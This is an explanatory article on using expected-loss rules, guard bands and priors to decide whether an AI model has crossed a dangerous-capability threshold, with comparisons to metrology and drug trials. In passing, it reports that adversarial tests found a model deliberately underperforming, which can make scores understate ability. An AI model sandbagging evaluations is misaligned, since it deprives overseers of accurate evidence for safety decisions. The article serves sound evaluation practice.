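# Expected-loss decision rules and the value of further testing near a capability threshold

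## The threshold verdict as a decision under uncertainty

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a safety policy or rule calls for stronger safeguards. Developers of advanced AI models set such thresholds for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. They then test each new model to decide which side of the threshold it is on. The answer is often clear, but sometimes a result is so close to the threshold that chance alone could have put it on the wrong side, and the developer still has to decide what to do with the model.

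Statistical decision theory, the study of choosing actions under uncertainty, gives a method for such cases. It needs the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and a loss for each kind of wrong verdict, which measures how bad that error would be. Weighting the losses by the probabilities gives each verdict's average loss, called its expected loss. The best verdict has the smallest expected loss. Metrologists, who specialize in measurement, use the same method to decide whether a machine part or an instrument meets its specification, and some of the vocabulary comes from them.

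### What a threshold sets in motion

Thresholds work as if-then rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes a scheme for the industry in which an "enabling capability threshold" marks abilities that could enable extreme harm if a developer deployed the model without additional safeguards. A separate threshold determines whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whatever its deployment plans. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), if an assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the listed levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment.

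Few of these thresholds are numerical. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists one developer with numerical limits: fewer than 1 answer in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry queries, and a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. Both limits concern a model's behavior, which is not quite the same as its capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts its thresholds in words and says the company cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed one. Setting a pass mark such as "50% of these tasks" therefore requires someone to first turn the words into tasks and a score. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on the threshold while they design the evaluation, because a dispute at that stage does far less damage than one over the final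 results.

### Why the measured score differs from the true score

A model's true score is the success rate it would have over unlimited runs of the tasks that define the threshold. Evaluators observe only a limited number of runs, and the number of successes varies from one batch to the next. A model with a true score of exactly 50% will succeed 42 times or fewer in about one of every fifteen batches of 100 runs.

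The usual measure of this scatter is the standard error. For independent runs it is the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*, where *s* is the measured success rate and *n* the number of runs. With 42 successes in 100 runs, it is 4.9 percentage points. Evaluators commonly report a range of about two standard errors either side of the score as a 95% interval, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that on small tests this interval contains the true rate less than 95% of the time. When they simulated 100-question evaluations of models with preset success rates, it did so only 92.5% of the time. They also warn that questions often come in related clusters, such as several about one passage of text, and that treating them as independent makes the error bars too narrow.

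More runs shrink the standard error but don't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that an observed rate depends on the model, the elicitation procedure (how hard and how skilfully the testers try to draw the ability out), the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same. A model can also underperform on purpose, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records from adversarial tests, so a score may understate ability. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) polled 166 experts, who generally agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainties and that the limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to apply.

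The calculations below account only for sampling error. This is also the convention in metrology. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every systematic effect it knows of. That assumption is mild for a gauge block but strong for a language model, so an evaluator who suspects weak elicitation should shift or widen the estimate before doing the calculations.

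### A verdict is an action

Whether the true score is below 50% is a question of fact that does not depend on anyone's decision, but a verdict leads to action. The OIML guide divides a conformity test into three operations: measuring the property, comparing the result with the requirement, and deciding on a subsequent action. It treats any statement that an item conforms as an inference with some probability of being true. The rule for choosing an action based on the measurement should depend on the consequences of a wrong decision.

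Developers already act on threshold verdicts before the facts are settled. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its then-unreleased model Astra. It tightened security controls, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them, and extended its monitoring. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. Anthropic had similarly released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 without having determined that the model needed them, and said that it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that it did not.

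Statistics alone therefore cannot determine the verdict. In *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, Phillips and Krystek (2014) describe evaluating uncertainty in industrial measurement as a technical activity, and selecting a decision rule as a business decision that involves costs. With a dangerous capability, many of the losses fall outside the business, so it is more important to write them down.

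### The loss table

The simplest version of the problem has two actions. Clearing a model means declaring that it is below the threshold and needs no added safeguards. Treating the threshold as crossed means applying the safeguards it calls for. Some procedures also permit a third verdict, "inconclusive". Since the model's true score is either above the threshold or not, the two actions have four possible outcomes, two of which are errors. The errors are a false clearance, in which a model is cleared although its true score is above the threshold, and a false alarm, in which the threshold is treated as crossed although the true score is below it.

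| | True score below the threshold | True score above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | 0 | 20 (false clearance) |
| **Treat as crossed** | 1 (false alarm) | 0 |

These illustrative numbers come from the example used in all the sections. The unit is arbitrary, and what matters is the loss ratio, which is the loss from a false clearance divided by the loss from a false alarm. Here it is 20. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) uses a table of the same form for approving factory processes and calls it a standard construction. In that setting, the ratio typically exceeds 1 when approving a bad process does more damage than rejecting a good one.

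A false alarm can trigger safeguards that disrupt legitimate work and use extra compute. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the computing power a model uses when it runs). False alarms and missed detections also tend to harm different people. OIML calls the probability of a false acceptance the consumer's risk and that of a false rejection the producer's risk, after the party each error often harms. The split is less clear for AI models, since false alarms harm users as well.

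Both correct verdicts have a loss of zero, even though safeguards cost money when a model needs them, because the table counts each loss relative to the best available action for that true state. Suppose that safeguards cost 1 unit whenever a developer applies them, that an unguarded model above the threshold does 21 units of harm on average, and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. For a model above the threshold, the total loss is then 21 on average if the developer clears it and 1 if the developer treats the threshold as crossed. Even a perfectly informed developer would lose that 1 unit, so it is subtracted from both entries, leaving 20 and 0. For a model below the threshold, the best action is to clear it, which involves no loss, so the entries stay at 0 and 1.

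Subtracting the same amount from the losses of both actions in one column leaves the gap between them unchanged, so it cannot change which action is better. It also avoids counting the safeguards twice. By this accounting, what OpenAI spent on Astra's safeguards in August would have been a loss only if Astra had turned out to be below the threshold. The subtraction also removes from the table any harm that would happen even with safeguards. The smaller of the two expected losses now equals the expected saving from knowing the true score perfectly, which helps in deciding how much further runs are worth.

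The table assigns the same loss, 20 units, to clearing a model just over the threshold and to clearing one far beyond it. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* mentions continuous and quadratic losses as alternatives but keeps the simple form because engineers can interpret and apply it directly. For a model near the threshold, this simplification does less harm than one might expect, provided the 20 units reflect the loss from clearing a model only slightly over it. In the example below, if the true score is above 50%, it is on average only about 52%, so a worst-case estimate for a far stronger model would be too high.

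### From prior to posterior

In the running example, the threshold is a 50% success rate, and a model succeeds in 42 of 100 independent runs. The standard error is about 5 percentage points.

To get from these figures to a probability, the evaluator needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible true score was before the test. The posterior distribution describes these plausibilities after the results are in. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior plausibility of a true score is proportional to its prior plausibility multiplied by the probability of the observed results if that score were the true one. The example uses a flat prior, under which every true score from 0 to 100% is equally plausible before the test.

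With a flat prior and this much data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 42% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The threshold is 8 points, or 1.6 standard deviations, above the centre. About 5.5% of a normal distribution lies further above its centre than that. This is the crossing probability, the probability that the true score is above the threshold given all evidence so far. OIML does the same calculation for a diode whose measured voltage is 1.4 standard deviations inside its limit, and gets a 92% probability that the diode conforms.

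The bell curve is an approximation, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend an exact alternative that is hardly more work. With a flat prior, the posterior is a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, whose two parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one. Here those are 43 and 59, which gives a crossing probability of 5.6%. The approximation is harmless at a score of 42% but could cause errors at a score near 0 or 100%.

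The choice of prior is more questionable than the use of a bell curve. Suppose earlier models in the same family gave the developer good reason to expect a true score of about 35%, give or take 10 points. Combining that prior with the same 100 runs lowers the centre of the posterior to 40.6% and the crossing probability to 1.8%. An expectation of 55%, held with the same confidence, would raise that probability to about 11%. A flat prior avoids arguments about the model's lineage, but it discards evidence that a developer may have.

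### Expected loss

The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Clearing the model costs 20 units if the true score is above the threshold and nothing otherwise:

Expected loss of clearing = 0.055 × 20 ≈ 1.10

Treating the model as crossed costs 1 unit if the true score is below the threshold:

Expected loss of treating as crossed = 0.945 × 1 ≈ 0.95

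So the better verdict is to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, although it is about 95% likely to be below it. Kaur writes Bayesian updating as prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. The flat prior puts half its weight on either side of 50%, so the odds started out even, and the 100 runs moved them to about 17 to 1 that the model is below the threshold. That is strong evidence, but the loss from a false clearance is 20 times the loss from a false alarm, so clearing the model requires odds better than 20 to 1.

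The same condition can be written as a probability. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses the rule that an item is approved when its probability of failure is no higher than the loss from a false rejection divided by the sum of the losses from the two errors. With losses of 1 and 20, the break-even probability, at which both verdicts have the same expected loss, is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and 5.5% is just above it.

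The developer should know that the verdict is a close call. The two expected losses differ by 0.15 units, and either 41 successes instead of 42 or the more optimistic prior would have reversed the verdict.

### What direct comparison and the 5% test leave out

The most obvious rule compares the measured score directly with the threshold, so it clears the model because 42% is less than 50%. OIML calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk, and notes that the chance of a wrong decision can be as large as 50% when the measured value is very close to the limit. If the measured score were 49% with the same standard error, the probability that the model had crossed the threshold would be 42%. Clearing the model would then have an expected loss of about 8.4 units, against 0.6 for treating the threshold as crossed, yet the rule would still clear it. With a bell-shaped posterior centred on the measured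 score, the rule minimises expected loss only if the two errors have equal losses. The usual remedy is to set the limit for clearance some way below the threshold, with a guard band between them.

A significance test at the 5% level accounts for sampling error but not for how bad each kind of mistake would be. Even with the same data and significance level, the result also depends on which hypothesis the evaluator takes as the default. If the default is that the true score is at or above 50%, such a model would score 42% or lower at most 6.7% of the time (5.5% by the normal approximation). That is over 5%, so the default stands and the evaluator treats the model as having crossed the threshold. If the default is that the true score is below 50%, a result of 42% gives no reason to abandon it, and the evaluator clears the model. Choosing the default amounts to judging which mistake is worse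 without specifying how much worse.

With the cautious default, the test happens to agree with the expected-loss rule in the running example, but the two can disagree when the losses change. If the loss from a false clearance were only 2 units, clearing the model would have an expected loss of 0.11 units, against 0.95 for applying the safeguards, yet the test would still treat the model as crossed. If that loss were 100 units and the measured score were 40%, the crossing probability would be 2.3%. The test would then clear the model at an expected loss of 2.3 units, against 0.98 for applying the safeguards. A 5% limit on the crossing probability is optimal for a loss ratio of 19, so an evaluator who adopts it out of habit has in effect chosen that ratio without considering the loss from either mistake.

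## Choosing the guard band that minimises expected loss

Comparing two expected losses settled the verdict for a score of 42%. An evaluator can make the same comparison for every possible score before the test begins to find the decision limit, the measured score at which the verdict changes. The guard band is the distance from the threshold down to that limit. Fixing the limit beforehand also stops anyone from adjusting the rule after seeing the score.

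### From the loss ratio to a decision limit

Write *p* for the crossing probability and *r* for the loss ratio, and measure losses in units of one false alarm. Clearing the model has an expected loss of *p* × *r*, and treating it as crossed has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* × *r* = 1 − *p*. Solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

Break-even probability = 1 / (1 + *r*)

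With the example's loss ratio of 20, the formula gives the 4.8% found earlier, so clearing the model is the better verdict only if the crossing probability is below that. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* derives the same formula for factory processes and stresses that it does not require a normal distribution.

The next step uses a normal distribution to convert the probability into a score. Under a flat prior, the crossing probability depends only on how many standard errors separate the score from the threshold. A normal distribution has 4.8% of its area more than 1.67 standard deviations above its centre, so the evaluator can clear the model only if its score is at least 1.67 standard errors below the threshold. Statisticians usually write this multiplier as *z*.

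Guard band = *z* × standard error = 1.67 × 5 ≈ 8.3 points

Decision limit = 50 − 8.3 = 41.7%

The model's 42% is just above the limit, so the evaluator treats the threshold as crossed. Because successes come in whole numbers, the evaluator clears a model tested over 100 runs if it has 41 successes or fewer. A single success can change the decision, which is uncomfortable but true of any rule with a cut-off. *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (2026) notes that error probabilities are particularly sensitive near a threshold, where small changes in the estimate can change the classification.

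The guard band mainly reduces losses from models just over the threshold. Without it, an evaluator would clear a model with a true score of 52% in about 34% of batches of 100 runs, for an average loss of 6.9 units. With the limit at 41.7%, the evaluator clears that model in about 2% of batches, and the average loss falls to 0.4. The guard band also causes more false alarms for models under the threshold. A model with a true score of 48% sets off a false alarm in 90% of batches instead of 34%, which adds about 0.55 units to its average loss. Even a model with a true score of 40% sets off a false alarm in more than a third of batches.

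The limit moves surprisingly little with the loss ratio:

| Loss ratio | Break-even probability | *z* | Guard band (points) | Decision limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 0.97 | 4.8 | 45.2% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.34 | 6.7 | 43.3% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 1.67 | 8.3 | 41.7% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 1.97 | 9.9 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.33 | 11.7 | 38.3% |

Doubling the ratio from 20 to 40 lowers the limit by only 1.5 points, so rough estimates of the losses are often enough to set the limit. For a model at 42%, however, a difference of 1.5 points could change the decision.

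If false alarms were the worse error, the ratio would be below 1 and the guard band would lie on the other side of the threshold. OIML gives the example of police enforcing a 100 km/h limit with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only when the radar reads 107 km/h or more. By the break-even formula, requiring 99.9% certainty means counting a wrongful ticket as 999 times as bad as a missed speeder.

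### Losses that grow with distance

So far, the loss from a false clearance has been 20 units, however far the model is over the threshold. Suppose instead that both losses grow in proportion to the distance between the true score and the threshold, and that each point above the threshold adds 20 times as much loss as each point below it. The evaluator now has to compare average distances as well as probabilities.

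Let *L*(*z*) be the average amount by which a standard normal variable exceeds *z*, counting zero whenever it does not. Its formula is

*L*(*z*) = φ(*z*) − *z* × [1 − Φ(*z*)]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and Φ is the share of its area below *z*. If the threshold is *z* standard errors above the measured score, the expected distance by which the true score exceeds the threshold is *L*(*z*) standard errors. The expected distance by which it falls short is *z* + *L*(*z*), because the difference between the two must equal the gap between the score and the threshold. The verdicts break even when *r* × *L*(*z*) = *z* + *L*(*z*), or

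(*r* − 1) × *L*(*z*) = *z*

With *r* = 20, this gives *z* ≈ 1.16. The guard band shrinks to 5.8 points, the decision limit rises to 44.2%, and the evaluator now clears the model at 42%. Clearing has an expected loss of 2.3 units, far less than the 8.1 units from treating the threshold as crossed, where one unit is the loss from a false alarm on a model one point below the threshold.

At the new limit, the crossing probability is about 12%, well over the 4.8% that the evaluator tolerated before. Among models that score 44.2%, those really over the threshold exceed it by only 2.5 points on average, while those really under it fall short by 7. False clearances near the limit are therefore mild compared with false alarms.

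The narrowing to 5.8 points comes almost entirely from assuming that a false alarm gets worse the further the model is below the threshold. If the loss from a false alarm is instead a flat 1 unit, as in the original table, and only the loss from a false clearance grows, by 10 units a point, then clearing a model 2 points over the threshold still gives the original loss of 20 units. Solving for the limit again gives a guard band of 8.4 points, almost exactly the original figure. Safeguards probably cost about the same to run on a model 2 points below the threshold as on one 20 points below. An evaluator who wants to use the narrower guard band should be able to explain why that is wrong in the case at hand.

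### What a prior does to the guard band

Suppose again that the losses are fixed, and that earlier models and training data gave the developer a prior for the true score with a mean of about 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points. If the prior and the sampling error are both normal, the posterior is normal too. OIML gives its mean as an average of the prior mean and the measured score, each weighted by one over the square of its standard deviation, and its variance as one over the sum of those weights.

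The measurement's standard deviation is half the prior's, so the measurement gets four times the weight. For a measured score *m*, in percent, the posterior is centred on 0.8 × *m* + 6 and has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The evaluator clears the model if that centre is at least 1.67 × 4.5 ≈ 7.5 points below 50, which means a measured score of 45.7% or less. The guard band is therefore 4.3 points, about half its previous width. A score of 42% now gives a crossing probability of 1%.

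A prior can narrow or widen the guard band, depending on where it is centred. In this example, raising the prior's centre by one point lowers the decision limit by a quarter of a point. The guard band is 8.3 points wide with a flat prior. It is wider than that when the prior is centred above about 46%, and reaches 10.6 points when the centre is 55%.

*Calculation of Measurement Uncertainty Using Prior Information* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 1998) calculates how much money a factory with a standard guard band of two standard errors could save by using its inspection records as a prior. It assumes that accepting a bad part costs 15 times as much as rejecting a good one. In the first example, 95% of past gauges had measured within tolerance, and using the records cut the expected cost of wrong decisions by 22%. In the second, 99% of past parts had measured within tolerance, the instrument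 was less precise relative to the tolerance, and the saving was 87%. Both figures assume that the records describe the new parts perfectly. They also slightly overstate the prior's benefit, because two standard errors is wider than the roughly 1.5 that a loss ratio of 15 justifies, and narrowing the guard band for any reason would have saved some good parts.

A developer may have only a handful of earlier models, some of them trained differently, whereas a factory makes thousands of similar parts. Phillips and colleagues warn that the production process must be stable and free of drift, and that a measurement far from the historical mean probably means that something has changed. OIML's formulas can be used to judge what counts as far. The measured score should vary around the prior's mean with a variance equal to the sum of the prior and measurement variances, which here gives a standard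 deviation of 11.2 points. A score of 42% is 12 points above the expected 30%, or about 1.1 standard deviations, which is not unusual. If the score were 60%, about 2.7 standard deviations above, the developer should question the prior before using it to discount the score.

A more basic reason for caution in this example is that the prior alone is enough to clear the model. It is centred on 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, which puts the crossing probability at 2.3% before any test, below the break-even probability. A developer who believed this prior would clear the model without testing it, so the 100 runs could change the decision only by overturning that clearance. Anyone reviewing such a decision should look at the evidence behind the prior at least as closely as at the test results.

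### How the guard band changes with the number of runs

For scores near 50%, the standard error is about 50/√*n* points, where *n* is the number of runs. Under a flat prior, the guard band is a fixed multiple of the standard error, so halving the guard band takes four times as many runs. The table shows the guard band in points at a loss ratio of 20 for each set of assumptions considered so far.

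| Runs | Standard error | Fixed losses, flat prior | Proportional losses, flat prior | Fixed losses, prior of 30% ± 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 16.7 | 11.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1,600 | 1.25 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

With 400 runs and a flat prior, a score of 42% would clear the model with almost 4 points to spare, but deciding whether the extra runs are worth doing requires a separate calculation.

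In the last column, the guard band is narrower with 25 runs than with 100, because 25 runs provide little evidence and the favourable prior almost entirely determines the decision. A small guard band can therefore result from either strong evidence or very little evidence. With 10 runs, the guard band would be slightly negative, so the evaluator would clear a model that scored exactly 50%.

AI developers already leave room below their thresholds, but mostly to allow for growth in ability between tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that developers can't run evaluations constantly. It describes setting a "safety buffer", measured in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or in months, and choosing a pass condition which indicates that the model is at least that far from the threshold. Perfectly precise tests would remove the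 need for a guard band but not for this buffer.

A developer may need both. If a model could plausibly gain 6 points before its next evaluation, the effective threshold today is 44%. Subtracting the 8.3-point guard band from that gives a decision limit of about 36%.

### Guard bands that hold one error rate fixed

Testing laboratories usually set guard bands without mentioning losses. Under *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, the laboratory chooses the highest probability of false acceptance it will tolerate and looks up the corresponding number of standard errors. A 5% limit gives 1.645 standard errors, and a 2.5% limit gives 1.96. OIML describes an international standard for workpieces whose default is 2 standard errors, which limits the probability of accepting a bad item to 2.3%. In the running example,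 these three guard bands put the decision limit at 41.8%, 40.2% and 40%, respectively.

*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* regards such rules as implicit approximations to a cost-based rule. Solving the break-even formula for the loss ratio shows that a rule with tolerated probability α implies a ratio of (1 − α)/α. The 5% limit gives the ratio of 19 mentioned earlier, a 2.5% limit gives 39, and the two-standard-error default gives about 43.

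The 5% limit suits the running example because the loss ratio there is close to 19. For a model scoring about 41.8%, using that limit would make the expected loss up to 0.7 units higher than under the best verdict if the ratio were really 5, but about 4 units higher if it were really 100. Assuming too low a ratio can increase the expected loss much more than assuming too high a ratio, because the loss from needless caution never exceeds that of one false alarm.

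"A 5% error rate" is also ambiguous. It can mean that 5% is the highest crossing probability at which the evaluator will clear a model, or that the evaluator would clear a model exactly on the threshold in 5% of batches. The two are the same with a flat prior and normally distributed measurement error, but they differ with an informative prior. Under the prior centred on 30%, the evaluator still clears a model only if its crossing probability is below 4.8%, but would clear a model with a true score exactly on the 50% threshold in 19% of batches, because its measured score has to fall only 4.3 points below its true score.

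Someone who trusts the prior won't mind this, because models of that kind should rarely be so capable. A regulator who suspects that the developer chose a convenient prior has good reason to mind, and can insist on the second kind of guarantee, which holds whatever the prior. Drug regulators still tend to prefer this kind of guarantee, even when they allow Bayesian methods. According to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first approach to trial design in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance is calibration to the Type I error rate, the rate at which useless drugs are approved. The post calls this discouraging, because mixing Bayesian and frequentist reasoning can make a mess of a trial. An evaluator who adopts the guarantee also gives up whatever a sound prior would have saved.

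Factories sometimes limit an error rate over their whole output instead. In OIML's ball-bearing example, the manufacturer wants at most 0.1% of its bearings to be faulty but pass inspection. To achieve this, it must lower the acceptance limit from 2 micrometres to 1.7, and about 7.5% of its bearings are then good but fail. OIML says that choosing between such combinations of error rates requires an economic analysis.

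### Decision limits that studies have optimised

*A megfelelőség értékelésének átalakítása a bizonytalanságok és kockázatok figyelembevételével*, a Hungarian study of conformity testing by Hegedűs, does that analysis for sensors used in the stability control of cars. After a heat-shock test, a sensor's reading of sideways acceleration may be off by at most 0.095 times the acceleration of gravity. Accepting a good sensor earns 1 unit of profit, and scrapping any sensor loses 3.8. Accepting a bad one loses 39, because later tests catch it only after the factory has built other parts around it.

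In the running example, scrapping a good sensor loses 4.8 units relative to the best action and accepting a bad one loses 35.2, a ratio of about 7. Hegedűs ran a simulation with 500,000 measurements and tried many pairs of upper and lower limits. The best pair raised the average profit per sensor from 0.8257 to 0.9966 units, or about 20%. But each sensor must also pass tests of 14 other properties, and including those tests reduces the improvement to between 1.5% and 3%. The measuring equipment also read low on average, so some of the gain probably came from correcting that bias, which doesn't require a cost model.

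The simulated gains in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* look far larger. In its main comparison, an evaluator measures 32 parts from a factory process and approves the process if its estimated quality index is high enough. At a loss ratio of 20, adding the optimal guard band cut the expected loss from 8.05 to 0.53 units, a reduction of 93%. At a ratio of 2, the reduction was 39%. These figures are for a process exactly on the threshold, where a guard band helps most. The calculation also counts every approval of that process as an error, so an evaluator who rejected everything would have had no loss. The simulation therefore shows how strongly a guard band suppresses approvals at the threshold, but it is little guide to the saving across the mix of processes that a real factory would test.

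Other work optimises the guard band without assigning a loss to each error. In *Metrics Related to Confusion Matrix as Tools for Conformity Assessment Decisions*, Božić, Runje and colleagues (2023) studied the diameter of bearing rings. They used a Bayesian model to calculate the risks of false acceptance and false rejection. To keep both risks low, they chose the length of the guard band from the behaviour of summary measures of the confusion matrix, which is the table of the four possible outcomes, two correct and two wrong.

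*Spatial Risk Assessment* (2026) applies the same idea to the granite table of a measuring machine, whose surface has a tolerance zone 7.5 micrometres wide. It calculates both risks at 40 points on the table for 21 candidate guard bands, ranging from 0.75 micrometres outside the tolerance limits to 0.75 inside. OIML notes that no guard band can minimise both risks, because lowering one raises the other. Any single measure used to choose a guard band must therefore weigh one risk against the other. Accuracy counts both errors equally, which amounts to a loss ratio of 1. Under a flat prior, an evaluator who maximised accuracy would be back to comparing the score directly with the threshold. Weighting the errors equally is a poor choice for a dangerous capability, and an evaluator can easily do it without noticing.

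Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked what significance level a drug trial should use to minimise the expected harm to patients. Regulators usually allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. Montazerhodjat and Lo weighted each error by its harm per patient, on a scale where death is 1, using 2010 data on the burden of disease in the United States. Approving a useless drug had a weight of 0.07, based on the average harm of medical side effects. Rejecting a drug that works had a weight equal to the severity of the disease, from 0.71 for pancreatic cancer down to 0.04 for chronic kidney disease. They also included harm to patients during the trial and from delay, assumed the drug had an even chance of working, and chose the number of patients together with the significance level.

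The optimal significance level was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, where rejecting a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, and 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver. For prostate cancer, with a severity of 0.05, it was 1.2%, which is stricter than the usual standard. The version published four years later under the same title (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The results have also influenced thinking about medical devices. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* presents the framework as a way to set the significance threshold according to patients' own tolerance for uncertainty.

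These significance levels measure how often a useless drug would pass, so they should not be read as break-even probabilities. For prostate cancer the two errors have similar costs, 0.07 and 0.05, so the break-even rule is to approve the drug whenever the probability that it is useless is below about 42%. The significance level can be as low as 1.2% because the model allows only two possibilities, no effect or one specific effect. With 2,414 patients in each arm of the trial, those possibilities lie more than 4 standard errors apart, so a cut-off roughly halfway between them makes both errors rare.

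The same thing happens on a smaller scale in *On the use of receiver operating characteristic curve analysis*, which weighs false positives four times as heavily as false negatives in a study of a possible diuretic. The best cut-off for the p-value was 0.036, so a result of 0.048 failed, although it would have passed the usual 5% test. Near a capability threshold, there is no such gap between the possible true values. True scores of 49% and 51% are both plausible, and no practical number of runs will separate them cleanly. An AI evaluator can therefore use the drug studies' method, but not their percentages.

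### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula of *z* standard errors is least reliable for small tests and extreme scores. If the threshold is a 10% success rate and a model fails all of 20 runs, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the guard band is also zero and the evaluator clears the model with complete confidence. The exact posterior under a flat prior peaks at zero but has a long right tail, and it gives a crossing probability of 11%. At a loss ratio of 20, the evaluator should therefore treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Clearing it would take 28 runs with no successes.

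Even the exact calculation is sensitive to the choice of prior here. A flat prior isn't neutral when the threshold is so low, because it gives a 90% probability, before the first run, that the model is over 10%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for an evaluator with no information, puts more weight on scores near 0 and 100%. With the same 20 failures, it gives a crossing probability of 3.9%, and the evaluator clears the model. Since the two priors lead to opposite verdicts, there is too little data to base the verdict on the test alone.

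Skewed data can also remove most of the benefit of a guard band in larger samples. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* repeated its simulation with lognormal measurements, which have a long right tail. At a loss ratio of 10, the normal formula reduced the expected loss by only 4%, compared with 86% for normal data. A bootstrap version, which estimates the failure probability by resampling the data, reduced it by 7%. The normal and lognormal simulations score errors slightly differently, so the comparison between them is rough.

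A different small-sample problem arises when the evaluator has to estimate the standard error from a few repeated measurements. The estimate is then uncertain, so the evaluator has to replace the normal distribution with the wider *t*-distribution. OIML's example is a laboratory screening for the steroid nandrolone, which estimated its measurement scatter from ten samples. Its multiplier for 95% confidence is 1.83, instead of the normal distribution's 1.64. If the 5-point standard error in the running example came from the scatter of ten batches, *z* would rise from 1.67 to about 1.86 and the guard band from 8.3 to 9.3 points.

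Misjudging the standard error outright is more dangerous. Suppose the 100 runs were 5 attempts at each of 20 tasks drawn from a larger set, and results on the same task agree often enough to double the variance. The standard error is then 7.1 points, and the decision limit should be 38.2%. An evaluator who treats the runs as independent and clears a model at 41.7% accepts a 12% probability that the model has crossed the threshold. The expected loss is 2.4 units, compared with 0.9 if safeguards had been applied.

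Phillips and colleagues tested this kind of mistake by setting the estimated standard deviations at 50%, 100% and 150% of their correct values. In every combination in their second example, the rule that used the prior cost less than the rule that ignored it. The rule without the prior performed worst when the factory overestimated its measurement error, because nearly all the parts were good and a wide guard band rejected many of them.

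For a single model near a dangerous threshold, underestimating the standard error can add more expected loss than overestimating it. If the evaluator takes the standard error to be 2.5 points when it is really 5, the decision limit rises to 45.8%, and clearing a model at that score has an expected loss 3.2 units higher than applying safeguards. If the evaluator takes it to be 7.5, the limit drops to 37.5%, and applying safeguards at that score has an expected loss only 0.9 units higher than clearing the model. An evaluator with a high loss ratio who is unsure of the standard error should therefore round it up.

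No multiple of the standard error protects against a test that systematically underestimates ability. If weak elicitation lowers a model's score by 5 points, the decision limit should be 5 points lower, whatever the number of runs. Adding runs without fixing the elicitation raises the risk of wrongly clearing a model, because the guard band shrinks. At 100 runs the guard band is 8.3 points, which is wider than the 5-point bias, but at 1,600 runs it is only 2.1 points, and the evaluator will confidently clear a model whose true score is 52%.

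## Where the loss figures come from, and deciding without them

So far the loss ratio of 20 has been an assumption. To replace it with an estimate, a developer has to estimate the loss from each kind of error, and for a dangerous capability one of those losses is extremely uncertain. Rough figures can still be useful, because the guard band changes slowly with the ratio between the two losses. There are also decision rules for a developer who can't assign any probabilities.

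### What goes into each loss

The loss from a false alarm is everything given up for safeguards that weren't needed, including staff time and computing power. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic expected that the security standard for models that could help a novice build a weapon would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related areas. The loss also includes benefits that legitimate users miss, since a filter that blocks questions about pathogens will also block some from vaccine researchers. If the developer holds the model back until the safeguards are ready, the delay adds to the loss.

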